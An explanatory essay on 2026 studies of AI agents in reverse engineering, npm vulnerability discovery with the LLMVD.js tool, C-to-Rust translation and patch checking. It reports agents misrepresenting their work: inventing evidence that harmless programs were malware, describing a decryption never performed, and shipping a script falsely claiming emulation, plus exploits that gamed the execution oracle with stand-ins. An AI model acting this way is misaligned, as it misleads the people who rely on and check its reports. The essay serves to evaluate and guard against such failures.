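Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a small program that asks for a password. The agent had a disassembler, which turns an executable into readable instructions, and could write and run its own scripts. It could not run the program itself. The researchers disguised the program with Tigress, a powerful academic obfuscator, and got usable results for 20 versions:

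| Disguise | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 |
| One technique | 4 of 6 |
| Two techniques | 3 of 6 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 |

Opus 4.6 beat one form of virtualisation in about 25 minutes, for $6. The unobfuscated program took two minutes and cost $0.43. Elastic Security Labs then retested six of the seven obfuscation methods that Opus had beaten, using the most aggressive settings. Opus beat all six, though the cost for one rose from $1.47 to $6.60.

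The failures partly reflect the budget. A second copy of Opus 4.6 supervised the runs and stopped any that seemed stuck, and the researchers think several of the failed runs might have succeeded with more money and some guidance. Six dollars is a small sum for someone who badly wants to understand one program, but a lot for a company that has to analyse thousands of suspicious files a day.

Protected code is easier to analyze for agents that can run it. In 2026, Quarkslab gave Opus 4.6, and later Opus 5, a series of protected programs and asked for the text strings hidden inside. The agents could use an emulator, which imitates the processor that the programs were built for. They typically recovered the strings by finding the routine that decoded them and either copying it into a Python script or running it in the emulator. This took about 45 minutes on average, but Quarkslab gives no success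 rate.

The paper says that the agents never defeated a protection and always went around it. That seems slightly too strong. In one session, the agent deobfuscated a single expression by extracting a complicated formula that seemed to depend on a variable x and working out that the result was the same for every x. But the general point stands, and it limits what a recovered string can prove. An agent can find the string without understanding the rest of the program, which is enough if only the string is needed, but not if the question is whether the program is malicious.

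The agents did badly on that question. Some of the test programs checked whether someone was debugging or emulating them, as protected commercial software often does. The agents repeatedly described these harmless programs as spyware or as malware controlled by a remote server, and sometimes made up evidence to support this.

The agents also gave unreliable accounts of their own work. One found a file containing the answers, returned them, and described a decryption it had never performed. Another delivered a script described in its header as recovering the hidden text by emulation. The script contained no emulator and only printed the text, which the agent had typed in. The text was correct, so checking only the output would not have revealed the problem.

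## Can agents find real vulnerabilities, and what must check their work?

Quarkslab found that an agent's account of its own work can be false, so a security team needs a way to check a reported vulnerability without trusting the agent. One way is to run an exploit and see whether it works. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes a tool built on this idea.

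The tool, LLMVD.js, uses agents to search JavaScript packages for vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the agents write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that triggers the vulnerability to show it is real. The packages come from npm, the public registry for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers. Developers build applications from these packages, so a flaw in one package can end up in many products.

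### Input that reaches a command

A taint-style vulnerability lets input controlled by an attacker reach a dangerous operation. One example is in version 2.0.0 of arpping, a package that pings devices on a network. Its ping function takes a list of addresses and does roughly this:

```
for each address in the list:
    exec("ping " + options + " " + address)
```

The function exec passes the finished text to the operating system as a command. Nothing here checks that the supplied address is actually an address, so an attacker who controls it can insert their own command, an attack called command injection.

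LLMVD.js also looks for three other kinds of flaw. In code injection, the package runs the attacker's input as JavaScript. In path traversal, the input selects a file that the attacker should not be able to reach. Prototype pollution is specific to languages like JavaScript, where objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype. Input that changes the prototype can change how objects behave throughout the program.

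Rule-based tools, which use no machine learning, find such flaws by following data from the input to the dangerous operation. Ni and colleagues compared LLMVD.js with three of these tools. FAST and Explode.js build a graph of the code and search it for dangerous paths, while NodeMedic-FINE runs the package and tracks where its inputs go. All three then use a solver to find an input that would trigger the flaw.

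JavaScript makes this hard. Programs don't declare the types of their variables, and Node.js's built-in functions are written in C++, so toolmakers often have to describe them by hand. Parsers break on newer language features, and solvers often run out of time on conditions that involve text.

### Four agents and an oracle

LLMVD.js has no taint tracker or solver. Instead, four agents work in sequence, all running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025:

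1. The Finder browses the files, searches for suspicious patterns and lists possible vulnerabilities. Its instructions favour including doubtful cases.
2. The Judge reads the code around each candidate and decides whether an attacker's input could reach the dangerous operation.
3. The Constraints Inferencer lists what an exploit would need, such as which function to call, what to pass to it and which checks to get past.
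4. The Exploiter writes an exploit, runs it, and uses the result to improve the next attempt.

With arpping, for example, the Finder should report the call to exec, and the Judge should trace the command back to the list of addresses.

An automatic check called an execution oracle then decides whether the exploit worked by running it and looking for a specified effect, instead of relying on the model's report. A path traversal exploit must read and print a file the researchers prepared, and a code injection exploit must trigger a marker function. For prototype pollution, the oracle inspects the properties that the exploit should have changed. For command injection, it looks for a trace left by the injected command, and LLMVD.js deletes old traces before each attempt so that they can't count again. If no exploit passes, the system can retry the package, up to three attempts in all.

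Running an exploit matters because one that looks plausible may do nothing. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits for high-profile vulnerabilities are now common on code-sharing sites.

### Known vulnerabilities

The main test used 517 packages with known vulnerabilities from two public benchmarks. LLMVD.js flagged 494 of them and produced exploits that passed the oracle for 490. Ni and colleagues then inspected those exploits by hand and accepted them for 433 packages, or 84% of the 517. The table shows how many packages each tool exploited, counting only accepted exploits for LLMVD.js.

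| Class | Packages | FAST | NodeMedic-FINE | Explode.js, whole package | Explode.js, told the file | LLMVD.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 159 | 6 | n/a | 50 | 80 | 152 |
| Command injection | 136 | 98 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 124 |
| Code injection | 42 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| Prototype pollution | 180 | 0 | n/a | 6 | 79 | 127 |
| Total | 517 | 111 | 42 | 61 | 223 | 433 |

The paper's abstract says that earlier program analysis tools confirmed less than 22%. That figure fits FAST's 111 but leaves out the 223 (43%) that Explode.js confirmed when the researchers told it which file to examine. The omission is defensible, since finding the file is part of the job, but the result suggests that much of Explode.js's trouble comes from handling whole packages rather than writing exploits. NodeMedic-FINE covers only two of the four classes, so its 42 should be compared with 178 packages,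 not 517. On command injection, FAST wasn't that far behind the agents.

These vulnerabilities were also public before GPT-5-mini's training data ended, so the model may have memorized some of them. In the first of two checks for this, Ni and colleagues ran LLMVD.js on 259 packages from a private collection that had dangerous data paths but no public exploits or security advisories. It produced accepted exploits for 244 (94%), compared with 127 for NodeMedic-FINE. This is good evidence against simple recall of published exploits, although NodeMedic-FINE had already flagged all of these packages, so they may be easier than most.

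Second, they rewrote 143 of the benchmark packages with Terser, a tool for shrinking JavaScript files. This renamed variables and functions, removed comments and changed the layout. They also disguised the packages' names. Successes fell only from 108 to 107. Renaming had a much larger effect on every model in the 2024 completion study.

The disguise was mild, though, and far weaker than the obfuscation that defeated Claude Opus 4.6 in Elastic's test. Terser can't rename built-in functions such as exec without breaking the program, and a search for command injection would look for those functions. In the example the paper prints, two of the package's own functions, setWith and baseSet, also kept their names.

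That example comes from lodash, a large library of general-purpose functions and the one package that LLMVD.js lost when the code was rewritten. In the original version, informative names and comments helped the Finder report eight possible vulnerabilities. In the rewritten version, which had about 1,046 files, it reported none and kept listing the same folders and running searches until it reached its limit of 54 steps. Ni and colleagues blame the missing names and comments. They may be right, but a single failure could also be bad luck. The package's size probably contributed too, since LLMVD.js generally failed more often on larger packages.

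### New packages

Benchmarks in which every package has a vulnerability can't show what happens when there is nothing to find. For a more realistic test, Ni and colleagues collected 17,151 packages published or updated on npm in December 2025, used text patterns to pick out potentially dangerous code, and sampled 65 packages for each of four classes. Nobody knew in advance which of these 260 packages were vulnerable.

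LLMVD.js flagged 112 packages and, for 84 of them, produced exploits that passed the oracle. Only 36 of the 84 passed manual review. FAST exploited two packages, and the other two tools exploited none.

The reviewers accepted 43% of the packages that passed the oracle, compared with 88% (433 of 490) on the benchmarks. The rejected exploits were of two main kinds. In some, the package needed a particular system or dependency, and the agent replaced the missing parts with its own stand-ins. In others, the exploit used internal functions, tests or example scripts that are not part of the package's public interface. In both cases, the effect that the oracle checks for did occur, but that doesn't show that an outsider could cause it.

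The reviewers found similar problems in the older packages, rejecting the exploits for 69 packages across the benchmarks and the private collection. In 34 of these, a prototype pollution exploit passed a built-in object, such as the shared prototype itself, directly to the package's function. A real attacker can usually supply only data, not such an object.

The acceptance rate was low for the new packages mainly because the agents found fewer real exploits, not because they produced many more false ones. Accepted exploits fell from 84% of the benchmark packages to 14% of the new ones, presumably because many of the new packages had no vulnerability to find. Exploits that passed the oracle but failed review rose from 11% of packages to 18%. A company scanning ordinary packages should expect results closer to those for the new packages, or worse, since these 260 had at least contained suspicious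 code.

Path traversal had by far the lowest acceptance rate, with 6 of 37 accepted. It accounts for 31 of the 48 rejections, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of flaw types.

The true number of vulnerabilities could be higher or lower than 36. Ni and colleagues think their strict rules probably excluded some real vulnerabilities, and they are re-examining the rejected cases. The count may also be too high, because the Judge treats every function that a package offers to other programs as open to attackers. Some developers expect the application that calls the function to check the input first, which is one reason why flaws in the private collection never received advisories. The researchers reported all 36 to the packages' maintainers, and three had acknowledged the reports by the time of the paper.

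Model fees averaged $0.089 per package across all the tests. At that price, scanning all 17,151 packages for one class of vulnerability would cost about $1,500. Having someone examine every exploit that passed the oracle would probably cost far more.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 published vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. According to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. But reports can far outnumber confirmed flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported more than 23,000 findings, only 126 of which had led to published vulnerability records, though others may still have been awaiting review or a fix.

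### Combining models with program analysis

Excluding exploits rejected in manual review, Ni and colleagues count eight packages that a rule-based tool exploited but LLMVD.js's agents did not. In some, the agent found the right place in the code but wrongly concluded that the package already cleaned its input or had fixed the flaw. In others, it loaded a lot of irrelevant code and lost track of the task.

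They conclude that program analysis remains a useful complement, particularly for tasks that need formal guarantees or deep reasoning about a program's meaning. But they predict that the benefits of tightly integrating it with language models may quickly diminish as the models improve.

Their main evidence for this is a comparison with PoCGen, which combines a language model with static and dynamic analysis. PoCGen starts from a published vulnerability report and only has to write the exploit, while LLMVD.js also has to find the vulnerability. With the same GPT-5-mini model and up to three attempts each, LLMVD.js produced accepted exploits for 268 of 299 packages, and PoCGen did so for 253. LLMVD.js was also slightly cheaper on average, at $0.085 per package against $0.097, although it cost more for prototype pollution vulnerabilities.

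That result is impressive given PoCGen's head start, but it covers only one hybrid tool, and Ni and colleagues' explanations are mostly about that tool's design. PoCGen gave the model long extracts of analysis output instead of compact facts, and a failed attempt could trigger many nearly identical requests. A hybrid without those problems might do better.

A year earlier, Christodorescu co-authored *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes SACTOR, a tool that uses a language model and static analysis to translate old C programs into Rust, a safer language. C gives programs direct access to memory, which is a common source of security flaws. Rust's compiler enforces rules that prevent many of these flaws, except in sections that the programmer marks as unsafe.

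SACTOR uses static analysis to split the C program into small pieces and order them so that the model translates each piece after the ones it depends on. The model first writes Rust that closely follows the C and may be unsafe, then writes a second version without unsafe sections. For the second version, an analyser called Crown supplies facts about pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), such as whether a pointer refers to an array and which part of the program owns the memory. After each translation, SACTOR connects the new Rust function to the original C program and runs the whole program's tests.

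DeepSeek-R1 did best on the first of two datasets, successfully translating 93 of 100 programs. On the second, it tied with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84 of 100. Larger programs were harder. GPT-4o produced verified final versions of only 10 of the 23 functions in a small URL parser, mostly because it couldn't write the code needed to connect the others to the C program for testing. Zhou and colleagues compare SACTOR with other complete tools, so these results don't show how much the static analysis contributed.

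Static analysis might matter more for translation than for finding vulnerabilities, because a single working exploit is enough to show that a package is vulnerable. LLMVD.js can be wrong about data flow many times as long as one attempt succeeds. But a translation has to behave correctly on every input, and tests cover only some of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only "soft equivalence", meaning that the program passes its end-to-end tests. The Rust compiler's memory checks don't depend on test inputs, but they don't show whether the new program does the same thing as the old one.

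Patches have the same problem as translations. *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Christodorescu also co-authored, shows that a coding agent's patch can pass every test and still contain vulnerable code. Rerunning the original exploit isn't enough either, because a manual audit in *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that a patch can stop the exploit without being safe or permanent.

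*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and six other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. LLMVD.js only partly meets that standard. Its oracle does not rely on the model's claims, but the exploit runs in the same environment as the check and can change it. This is how exploits with stand-ins for missing parts passed. Ni and colleagues suggest adding rule-based checks or another model to discourage such exploits. For example, a simple rule could reject any exploit that redefines a built-in function, but judging whether an attacker could realistically supply an input would be harder to automate.
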